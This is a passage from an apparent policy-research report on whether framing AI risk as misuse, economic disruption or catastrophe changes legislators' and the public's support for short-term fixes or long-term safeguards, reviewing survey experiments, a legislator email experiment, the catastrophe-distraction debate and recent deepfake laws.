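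Electoral competition can even encourage investment. On balance, Swedish councillors thought increasing investment was a better way to win votes than cutting it to pay for tax cuts or popular spending. In earlier work on municipal finances between 1998 and 2018, Cronert and Nyman found that investment rose by roughly 0.2% to 0.25% of the local economy when an election went from a certain win to a toss-up.

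When Cronert and Nyman asked directly what mattered in decisions about major investments, councillors gave the highest ratings to broad support in the council and to confidence that a later government would not revoke the decision. They rated a budget surplus lower, and visible gains before the next election lower still. These answers may be self-flattering, since politicians would rather say they value consensus than admit they want public credit for a project. But the ratings fit Jacobs's argument that doubts about whether a policy will survive can remove the reason to adopt it.

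### Are voters as impatient as politicians think?

Pessimism about voters may also be common among politicians outside Canada. According to a summary of an episode of Not Another Politics Podcast, politicians across democracies are consistently more cynical than the public about how voters make up their minds. This doesn't necessarily mean they think voters are impatient, but if politicians hold back from lasting policies because of what they believe about voters, it matters whether those beliefs are correct.

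The best-known evidence on their side comes from a 2009 article by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, who compared election results in American counties with government spending on disaster relief and disaster preparedness. Voters rewarded relief but not preparedness, which gives politicians an electoral reason to favour relief.

However, county totals can't show why people voted as they did. Many voters, however patient, may not have rewarded preparedness because they never realised that the government was choosing between it and relief. Others may have cared more about other issues.

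Survey experiments avoid this problem by telling people about the choice. Jacobs and his colleague Scott Matthews asked Americans about an invented reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would impose costs early and bring benefits later. According to *Does Timing Matter?*, support fell as the benefits moved further away, more because people doubted that the government would use the money wisely in the meantime than because they were impatient. The bias towards the short term was strongest when the researchers encouraged people to think about what the reform would cost them personally, which recalls the harsher description of the Canadian bridge.

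In later experiments, Jacobs and Matthews found that people were more willing to support a long-term investment when an institution they trusted was in charge of it. They also preferred policies that barred politicians from spending the money on anything else. If distrust is the real obstacle, a government can address it, for instance by reserving a levy on AI companies for the office that tests their systems.

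A 2019 Finnish survey experiment found even more patience. About 830 adults each made seven choices between two invented policies. The researchers used a conjoint experiment, randomly varying each policy's features, including its subject, its cost and when its benefits would arrive, to measure how much each feature matters when people have to weigh several at once. Policies with benefits in 5 to 10 years were as popular as those with benefits within two years. Only a wait of 20 to 30 years reduced support, by about 3.7 points.

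A large tax rise reduced support by about 19 points, so the Finns cared far more about what a policy would cost than about when it would work. A small tax rise made almost no difference when the benefits came soon, but it reduced support by about 7 points when people had to wait 20 to 30 years for them. Support also fell by about 6 points when either politicians or experts supported a policy and the other group was sceptical. Unlike Jacobs and Matthews, the Finnish researchers found no reliable sign that people who distrusted politicians were less patient.

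The survey and election findings could both be right. People in a survey read that a policy will bring benefits in eight years, and they accept the wait. In an election, they know about the relief cheque but not about the damage that better preparation prevented. A politician who expects no electoral reward for prevention may therefore be right, but mistaken in blaming voters' impatience. If so, she would gain more from making the benefits visible than from trying to make voters more patient.

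### From bridges to AI

Politicians can choose the lasting option unusually easily when a bridge is failing. Residents can see that it is falling apart, and engineers know roughly how long a new one will last. Voters see construction within months, and drivers can use the new bridge for decades.

A duty on AI companies to report incidents has none of these advantages. Its early costs fall on companies that can complain loudly, while its benefits would partly be accidents prevented, which are hard to see. Experts disagree about how likely the worst accidents are, and a regulator could do everything right and still be unable to name anyone it had saved. In this respect the duty is more like disaster preparedness than a bridge. The Canadian majority for the lasting option is therefore probably the result least likely to carry over to AI.

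Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023) give another reason for caution in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, although they studied the American public and not politicians. They measured patience by asking people to divide money between earlier and later payments, using a method that separates impatience from dislike of risk. They then described a local water system that needed repairs. Households could pay the same amount each year for five years, or pay less at first and more later. More patient people were 5 to 7 points more likely to choose the constant payments, as one would expect, because they gave more weight to the higher later bills.

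The same measure did not predict support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, removing carbon from the air, reducing public debt or investing in education and skills. The preference helped to explain a choice about pipes but not choices about larger and more complicated problems, and AI is surely one of those. A councillor who chooses the sixty-year bridge may therefore be no more likely than her colleagues to support a licensing regime for AI.

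The effects of cost are more likely to apply to AI, since they appeared among politicians in two countries and among the public. An AI bill also has early costs, and opponents can describe them much as the second Canadian survey described the detour. A technology minister might read that a licensing rule will delay new products, or that small firms in her constituency will miss a season's sales while foreign competitors keep selling. The Canadian result suggests that she would be less likely to support the rule after reading the second description, though the survey's design cannot prove this.

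The politicians in these surveys didn't have to live with the consequences of their answers, such as facing drivers after choosing the new bridge. Most of the evidence on lasting projects also comes from local councils. Sheffer and colleagues expect similar behaviour at other levels of government because earlier research found similarities between local and national politicians, but national ministers deal with more lobbyists and have less direct control over what gets built.

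These experiments also varied an option's cost, timing or description, but never the kind of danger it was meant to prevent. To better match the choice between AI frames, researchers could keep the bridge and both plans the same, then warn some councillors that criminals might sabotage the bridge, others that its closure would eliminate local jobs, and the rest that it could collapse with hundreds of people on it.

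## What happened when AI frames were tested on legislators?

An email experiment from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, is the closest anyone has come to testing AI frames on legislators. The offices of US state legislators engaged more with an email that told a story about AI, or offered expert information, than with one that only introduced the sender. Engagement showed no detectable difference between emails about technological competition and emails about ethics. Later surveys of officials asked everyone the same questions about which AI laws they support, so the answers can't show how framing affects that support.

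### Six versions of an email

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI in December 2021. Some offices received a story, others received expert information with a fact sheet, and the control group received only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each email also stressed either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. The researchers randomly assigned the six resulting versions.

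One story was about growing competition between the US and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. To measure engagement, the researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, signed up for the webinar, or attended it.

Legislators given a story engaged 34% more than the control group, and those given expert information engaged 28% more. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because governments had been setting up task forces and fellowships on the assumption that legislators mainly lacked technical knowledge. The competition and ethics frames drew equal engagement, among both Republicans and Democrats.

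The competition frame, which Schiff and Schiff call "economic", stressed falling behind other countries rather than losing jobs, so it differed from the economic disruption frame. The ethical frame used Williams's arrest, which is at best an awkward example of misuse because police officers who trust a faulty match cause harm without intending to. None of the emails used a catastrophe frame. The experiment therefore compared two frames that legislators often hear, but it didn't cleanly test economic disruption, misuse or catastrophe, the three frames that might push them towards a fix or a safeguard.

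The study also had to represent each frame with particular examples. The ethical email used a wrongful arrest, a vivid story with a named victim, and one about biased credit scores might have drawn less engagement. Equal engagement with these emails therefore doesn't establish that legislators find competition and ethics equally interesting in general.

### How many offices is 34%?

A 34% increase can be large or tiny, depending on how many control-group offices engaged. Neither the article's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's summary for a London School of Economics blog gives that number. The table shows what the increases would mean at three invented rates of control-group engagement, assuming that about 2,400 offices received each kind of content.

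| Control offices that engaged | Engaged with expert information | Engaged with a story | Extra offices per 100 emailed a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (2%) | 61 | 64 | 0.7 |
| 240 (10%) | 307 | 322 | 3.4 |
| 720 (30%) | 922 | 965 | 10.2 |

Few people click on links in unsolicited emails, so the true rate was probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom. If so, the great majority of offices ignored the email whichever version they received, and the result would be weak evidence that stories influence legislatures. A campaigner might still be pleased with it, because emails cost almost nothing and a few interested legislators can be enough to start a bill.

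At any of these rates, the gap between stories and expert information could easily be due to chance, which is why Schiff and Schiff describe the two as equally effective. If 10% of offices engaged, the experiment could also have missed a true difference of one percentage point between the competition and ethics frames, or about a tenth of all engagement. The results are therefore better evidence against a large difference between the frames than for no difference at all.

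Offices in high-capacity legislatures, which have more staff and resources, engaged much more overall than those in legislatures that may meet for only a month a year. Schiff and Schiff see this as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information were also the hardest to reach. Offices also engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

The researchers couldn't assign capacity or past laws at random, so the links between these factors and engagement are only associations. A well-staffed office may engage more because it cares more about technology, or because someone there has time to read the email.

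### What a click leaves out

The person who clicked may have been an assistant rather than the legislator, and legislators who oppose regulation have as much reason to read about AI as those who support it. The experiment did not measure which laws legislators favoured, how urgent they considered AI or how far ahead they were planning.

Two legislators whom the experiment counted as engaged could support very different laws. One who read about China may want to fund research, while one who read about Williams may want to restrict facial recognition.

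There is some evidence that policymakers can adopt a frame without giving it much weight in their decisions. In *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), a dissertation that also covers the email experiment, Daniel Schiff analysed what US federal policymakers wrote and said about AI. He found that they paid a good deal of attention to its social and ethical side, but often treated these matters superficially, as part of a larger concern with innovation and geopolitical competition.

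Researchers can measure policy positions directly, although it takes more work than sending emails. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment with about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly picked four for each legislator to see whether a briefing changed their position on the bill.

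The same method could test the three AI frames on a single licensing bill, but 75 legislators would be too few. Each frame would have a group of 25, and if support were near 50%, a gap of 25 percentage points between two groups could still be due to chance. A researcher would need several legislatures, or several AI bills in one legislature.

Another reason for caution is that the email experiment took place in 2021, when an email about AI may have been the first that an office had received on the subject. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, a 440% increase since 2022, as Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Since offices in states without AI laws engaged most, the same emails might have less effect on legislators who have already voted on several AI bills. They might also have more effect, because AI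 now matters to voters, and the 2021 experiment can't show which is true.

### What local officials support

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships before and after ChatGPT's release, with 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Each time they drew a new random sample. (An earlier survey of local officials, *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, dates from October 2020 and was about the use of AI, not ways of presenting its risks.)

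According to the survey's preprint, also titled *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), 80% of officials supported policies on data privacy, 76% supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and 72% supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Most officials must therefore have supported at least two of these policies, even though the three address different harms. This counts against any simple theory in which a policymaker adopts one frame and then supports only the remedies that go with it.

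The officials, however, could support privacy rules, retraining and safety rules together without finding the money for any of them, whereas the Canadian politicians had to choose between the repairs and the new bridge. Many of the officials also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and felt too poorly informed to do so. Their support is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a limited budget.

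Most of the officials expected AI to have negative effects on jobs, and about three quarters favoured retraining. But 58% opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that is another common proposal for an economy with less work. The economic disruption frame may get legislators to take job losses seriously, but these figures suggest that it doesn't determine which remedies they will accept.

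The safety figure is hard to interpret for a different reason: "safe, robust and fair" could describe a system that doesn't discriminate against job applicants or one that doesn't escape human control. People worried only about discrimination and people worried only about extinction could both have agreed, so the 72% can't be read as support for the safeguards usually paired with the catastrophe frame.

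The survey also can't show how far ahead the officials plan. Hatz and colleagues asked whether each policy would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. An official who normally plans only as far as the next budget could answer that question without changing how she makes decisions.

Support for government regulation of AI in general rose sharply between the two surveys.

| Officials who supported government regulation of AI | 2022 | 2023 |
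|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. A change in the party balance of the sample can't explain the overall increase, because the share of Republicans, who were less supportive, grew from 55% of respondents in 2022 to 59% in 2023.

ChatGPT may not account for the whole increase. The months between the surveys also brought GPT-4, popular image generators and growing public concern about AI, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. Even if ChatGPT was responsible, officials did not encounter it through a single frame. An official might have tried it and been impressed, read that it would help fraudsters, or worried about the jobs in her town's offices. Any of these could have led to the same answer,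 and the survey did not record which applied.

### Why a survey can't separate the frame from the person

Even if a survey found that officials who worry most about catastrophe are also more likely to support a licensing law, the catastrophe frame might not be why they support it.

Suppose that 60 of 100 Democratic officials and 20 of 100 Republican officials worry most about catastrophe. Suppose also that this worry has no effect on their views of licensing, which 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support. Among the 80 worried officials, 48 Democrats and 8 Republicans would support licensing, or 70%. Among the other 120, 32 Democrats and 32 Republicans would, or 53%. The survey would show a 17-point gap between the two groups even though the catastrophe frame had no effect on support.

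In this example, a researcher could discover the mistake by comparing officials within each party, which would make the gap disappear. But she can do this only for characteristics she has measured. An official may have a brother who works at an AI company, or may distrust large firms in general, and either could influence both the official's fears and vote. The researcher also can't rule out that officials chose the frame to fit the policy.

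The real survey gives some reason to consider party as an explanation. Democrats and Republicans held more similar views on what AI would do than on which policies to adopt. If fears alone determined policy preferences, officials with similar expectations should have wanted similar laws. Party seems to influence how officials respond to a warning. This is also a problem for Schiff's *How new issues become polarized*, which draws partly on a survey of 129 state legislators.

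An official's job may also affect which AI rules they favour. *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors* (2026) uses a survey of more than 190 organisations and individuals in France, Germany and Switzerland, some in AI policy and others in banking, health or social welfare. The researchers expected generalists, who work across several sectors, to favour a single set of AI rules for the whole economy, and specialists to favour separate rules for their own sector. They found some evidence that generalists do, but they call it only indicative. The respondents included organisations outside government, so the results are not only about lawmakers.

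If the pattern is real, it suggests that a health official might prefer rules for medical AI whichever warning she had read, because she knows that field and has influence in it. But the frame may have come from her position, as with the labour committee that describes AI as a question about jobs.

### No test of the three frames yet

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned warnings about AI misuse, economic disruption and catastrophe to legislators, their staff or civil servants. Campaigners have briefed parliamentarians on extinction risk, but this was advocacy, not an experiment.

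Researchers have run other experiments with officials that treat AI as a tool for government. Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, study when bureaucrats want to use AI in public services. König and Weissmueller, in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, study when civil servants would let AI deal with clients who need empathy. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, a registered experiment on how policymakers like to receive research, measures their attitudes to AI only as a possible explanation for their answers. The missing experiment would treat AI as a danger that government has to manage.

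Some tests of AI frames used members of the public rather than legislators. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) compared messages among 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk were the least effective at mobilising them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* discusses a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. These results may not apply to legislators, because passing a law is a different decision from joining a campaign, and officials have advisers, a party and a budget to consider.

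*The effect of psychological bias on public officials' attitudes towards the implementation of policy instruments* did measure how a frame affected officials' choice of remedy, though its experiment was not about AI. Officials who read about a risk in negative terms were more reluctant to use indirect instruments, which generally work through other organisations, than direct ones, which the government runs itself. The effect was stronger when the researchers prompted them to think about the public interest than about their own interests.

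If this carried over to AI, a frightening description of the risk might lead officials to prefer government inspectors to private auditors paid by companies. We still wouldn't know whether they would choose a short-term fix or a long-term safeguard, since a government can employ inspectors for a month or for decades.

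## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the harm AI already does. In experiments with 10,800 members of the public, headlines about catastrophe made people see AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. This finding may not apply to legislators, who, unlike the participants, have to divide limited time between issues.

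### What the critics claim

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed it. Weeks later, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to the philosopher Huw Price (2024) in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

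Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender applied the argument to regulators in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The real harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft by management software. They accuse AI companies of publishing poor research that points regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender made a similar case again to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

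Critics use "distraction" to mean different things. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a contrast effect, in which misinformation and privacy hazards look trivial beside the end of humanity. Other critics assume that attention is limited, so time spent on extinction reduces the time left for biased algorithms. But that time could come from other topics. A newspaper that prints more about extinction might print less about house prices and keep its reporter on facial recognition. The accusation that companies intend to distract the public is a separate claim, since a company could try to do so and fail.

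### Does a huge risk deserve attention anyway?

Price answers the *Nature* editors with a rule from risk management. The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew, NASA's managers said they had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests that the acceptable risk is no higher than commercial aviation's, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

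On this view, setting the danger aside requires much stronger proof than looking into it. That is a good answer to people who call catastrophe a fantasy, but it doesn't rule out that talking about catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. A government could accept Price's rule and still find that its only AI adviser had spent the year on extinction while nobody looked at wrongful arrests.

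Price accepts that time and money are limited, and recommends dealing with both kinds of risk together. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. For example, an outside audit could check a system for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, though the auditors might need different skills for each.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raises a different objection, that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. When the extinction statement appeared, a pandemic was still under way and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. The article argues that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should have shut down their data centres. Price's rule concerns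 the size and probability of a danger, so it doesn't settle this dispute about timing. But a distant danger can require early action if the safeguard takes years to build, as a licensing regime would.

### Five headlines and a questionnaire

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the May experiment. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

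Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the catastrophe headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
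| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted the p-values upwards because, with that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

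The headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more capable of causing one, although the effect was modest and less certain on the ten-point scale. Most of the estimated effects on ratings of present harms were also positive. In February, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing present harms too, but this effect was weaker in June. If the February result is real, alarm about catastrophe spread to present harms rather than drawing attention away from them.

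In the May experiment, the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42. This narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), but that is a poor reason to dismiss it, since 0.051 is practically the same as 0.049. Participants thought present harms would matter less but did not think them less likely, as the contrast effect predicts. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall, which is a better reason for doubt. The results might differ because half the May participants were British, or because each person in May rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, while everyone in June rated all of them. The difference may also be due to chance.

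The June p-values imply a margin of error of less than 0.3 points on the ten-point scales. The June data are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three measures of concern about present harms. This is fairly strong evidence that a few headlines don't distract people much, at least among Americans who answer online surveys.

The experiments are weaker evidence about attention. Someone can rate extinction and wrongful arrests at 8 out of 10 each, because rating one highly doesn't require rating the other lower. Participants read the headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The experiments also grouped bias, misinformation and job losses together as present harms, so they can't show whether the catastrophe frame competes more with the misuse frame or with the economic disruption frame.

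Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in May and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those measures are closer to political choice, but the main article reports effects only on perceived capability, likelihood and impact. People may become more afraid of catastrophe without changing their views on any law.

An event of about an hour may also change people's beliefs. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The respondents' average estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the survey included no questions about present harms.

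### What would people act on?

People who worry about catastrophe may still do nothing about it. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and his colleagues asked Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

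Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last. Among people aged 18 to 24, messages about existential risk ranked fourth of six.

This method forces people to choose, which the headline experiments didn't, but it only ranks the messages. The winning message might move one person in a thousand to write to a senator, and the losing one might move almost as many. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a whole theme's average. The mental health average, for example, rose to zero, the neutral point, once the researchers left out a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

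The weapons messages were relatively successful even though such weapons could also kill on a vast scale, so people may have been put off by how unfamiliar an AI takeover is rather than by the size of the disaster. The researchers similarly suggest that people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this explains reactions to AI.

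Trippenbach and two of his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, which run public campaigns, and the fourth author works for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to find messages that would mobilise people, and they had already argued for a focus on everyday harms. But they also take extinction risk seriously and would presumably have welcomed a popular way of talking about it. Their interests are a reason to want an independent replication, but not to assume that the ranking is wrong.

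People in the focus groups cared a great deal about their work, but they rarely saw the threat to their jobs as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The economic disruption frame could therefore score higher than other messages and still put less pressure on legislators than that score suggests.

In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the Seismic Foundation found that AI in general ranked low among the problems people considered important, behind war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that few people have searched online for "AI extinction", apart from a brief peak around the statement of May 2023. Search data are a crude measure of interest. Still, if extinction gets so little public attention, it can't be drawing much away from wrongful arrests, and both seem to get less attention than the cost of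 living.

The researchers hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safeguards that also reduce catastrophic risk. After news reports about a teenager's suicide and his conversations with a chatbot, for example, legislators might require safety testing before release, independent audits and rules on liability. Or they might settle for age limits and parental controls. The researchers warn that campaigns framed around everyday harms could mobilise people but stall at such measures, which would calm the public without giving regulators any lasting ability to examine AI systems.

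### What kind of rules do people want?

Whether a message moves people to act may reveal little about which policies they prefer. Someone who never signs a petition may still want strict controls on the most dangerous AI systems. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about policy directly. In December 2025 they showed pairs of invented regulatory proposals to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or to companies, and worked at the national or international level. The researchers varied these features at random, as in the Finnish experiment on patience.

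People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. People chose safety-first proposals more often in every country, although in China the difference could have been chance.

The researchers asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and introduced each with a balanced account of benefits and risks. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three, but opinions about who should be in charge varied more. People preferred governments to companies for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. The area of use may therefore affect whom people trust to act more than how much safety they want. However, these areas were not competing frames, and none of them represented the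 loss of control over AI.

People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. This is only an association, because the researchers didn't vary how worried people were, and a cautious temperament could produce both the worry and the preference. As in the survey of American local officials, the word "safety" also didn't specify a danger, so one person may have imagined a robot soldier and another an unfair dismissal.

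Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety among elite respondents, those with a good education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. Most national legislators fit that description. This suggests that averages for the whole public may overstate how much legislators care about safety relative to innovation, although it is risky to infer legislators' views from such a group.

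### Does public concern reach Congress?

Legislators could respond to the public even if they don't share its views. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this on Twitter between 2017 and 2019. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and used keywords to identify three frames: innovation (economic growth and productivity), ethics (issues such as bias and privacy), and competition (rivalry with other countries, mainly China).

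He then compared the two groups week by week. The table shows how many more tweets members of Congress posted in a week when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies.

| Frame | Usual weekly tweets by Congress | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
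| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. A further analysis that allowed for delays of up to two weeks and for *New York Times* coverage showed the same pattern. Congress had very little influence on the public.

The contrast between innovation and ethics is less certain than this conclusion implies. The estimate for ethics is too imprecise to rule out either zero or an effect as large as the one for innovation. The public may have led on ethics too, and the data support that possibility about as well as they support the claim that the public led only on economics. Economics here means growth, so a tweet celebrating AI's contribution to productivity would count. The economic disruption frame, which covers lost jobs and unequal gains,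 and the catastrophe frame were not tested separately.

Schiff is also cautious about claiming causation, because a news story could have prompted both voters and legislators to tweet in the same week. People who used the hashtag #AI were not a representative sample of the public and were probably more enthusiastic about technology than most. An earlier study of 100 policy topics found that Congress's priorities did not follow the general public's, though more attentive groups, such as party supporters, had some influence.

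His descriptive figures may be the most useful part for judging how much legislators depend on the public. Over the three years, the ethics frame grew from almost nothing to around half of what members of Congress tweeted about AI. In the public tweets, it rose only from 5% or 6% to about 8%. Legislators evidently adopted this frame without waiting for much of the public to do so, perhaps because of experts, campaign groups or colleagues. If they can adopt a frame that way, one could also distract them without any change in voters' concerns.

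### A legislator's calendar

Suppose a committee chair has time for six hearings before the summer and plans to hold three on discrimination by hiring software and three on rural broadband. After a briefing on extinction, she adds two hearings on loss of control over AI, so she has to cancel two others. If she cancels two on hiring software, the warning has drawn attention away from present harms, as critics claim. If she cancels two on broadband, the committee holds five hearings on AI instead of three, and hiring discrimination gets as much time as before.

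A survey wouldn't distinguish these cases. The chair could sincerely rate discrimination as an 8 both before and after the briefing and still cancel the hearings on it, because the extinction witnesses were more famous or a party leader had asked for them. Her voters' ratings would reveal even less. The email experiment with state legislators doesn't help much either, since it measured clicks rather than time spent on an issue.

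The distraction hypothesis can also fail for a legislator because, unlike a newspaper reader, she can add staff hours. Public alarm might persuade her to hire a technology adviser, who would then also have time for present harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants. A small office may take a year to add those hours, though.

Committee calendars, staff assignments and written questions to ministers would be more direct evidence than opinion surveys. A researcher could measure how much time legislators spent on each kind of harm before and after the statement of May 2023. She would have to account for ChatGPT, which had appeared six months earlier and made legislators more interested in AI of every kind. Time spent on present harms could have grown after the statement, but less than it would have without it. If some committees heard from the signatories soon after the statement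 and similar ones did not, comparing them would help.

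## What do governments do when they see AI risk as misuse?

Governments that treat AI risk as misuse have quickly banned fake intimate images. They have also funded an institute that tests AI models and written rules for buying synthetic DNA, both of which could reduce harm for many years. The misuse frame can therefore accompany long-term safeguards as well as quick bans, though these cases don't show that it caused either.

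### Fake intimate images

A teenager can use AI to turn a classmate's holiday photograph into a realistic nude. The harm is visible and has a victim and usually a culprit, so it fits the misuse frame about as well as any AI harm could.

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, and again in January 2025 after the first bill ran out of time. Congress passed it that April, and the president signed it on 19 May. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the law immediately made it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish someone's intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. Online platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. They must now take an image down within 48 hours of receiving notice, a rule enforced by the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency.

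The criminal ban took effect 11 months after the first bill, and the takedown duty 23 months after it. The duty's one-year wait after signing is long for a short-term fix, but the duty otherwise fits the definition.

The European Union moved faster. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, did not include the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The amended law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026, about nine months after the two institutions proposed it.

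Unlike the American takedown duty, the ban covers the AI system as well as the picture. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that a provider can break the rule either by building a system for making such images or by offering one that makes them as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. A company can therefore be liable for failing to prevent misuse that it never intended. In Stone's terms, the law adds an inadvertent story about the developer to the intentional story about the user. This liability gives companies a reason to build protections into future systems, which has a longer-lasting effect than removing images one at a time.

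The same amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules require developers to manage risks and keep humans in charge, and they come much closer to a long-term safeguard. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports that the EU published the change nine days before the first of these rules were due to apply. The change moved their start date from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI in already regulated products to August 2028.

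The Commission proposed delaying the safeguards first, and the ban came later, which suggests that the ban didn't cause the delay. The ban may have made the package easier to vote for, since few politicians want to oppose a measure against child abuse images, but the dates alone can't show that. The digital rights network EDRi objects to both the delay and the ban. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) accepts that the images do real harm but argues that the EU rushed the ban and bypassed Article 112, which already provided a process for reviewing the list of prohibited uses. If EDRi is right, the misuse frame may have led to less careful drafting, even if it didn't cause the delay.

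### From safety to security

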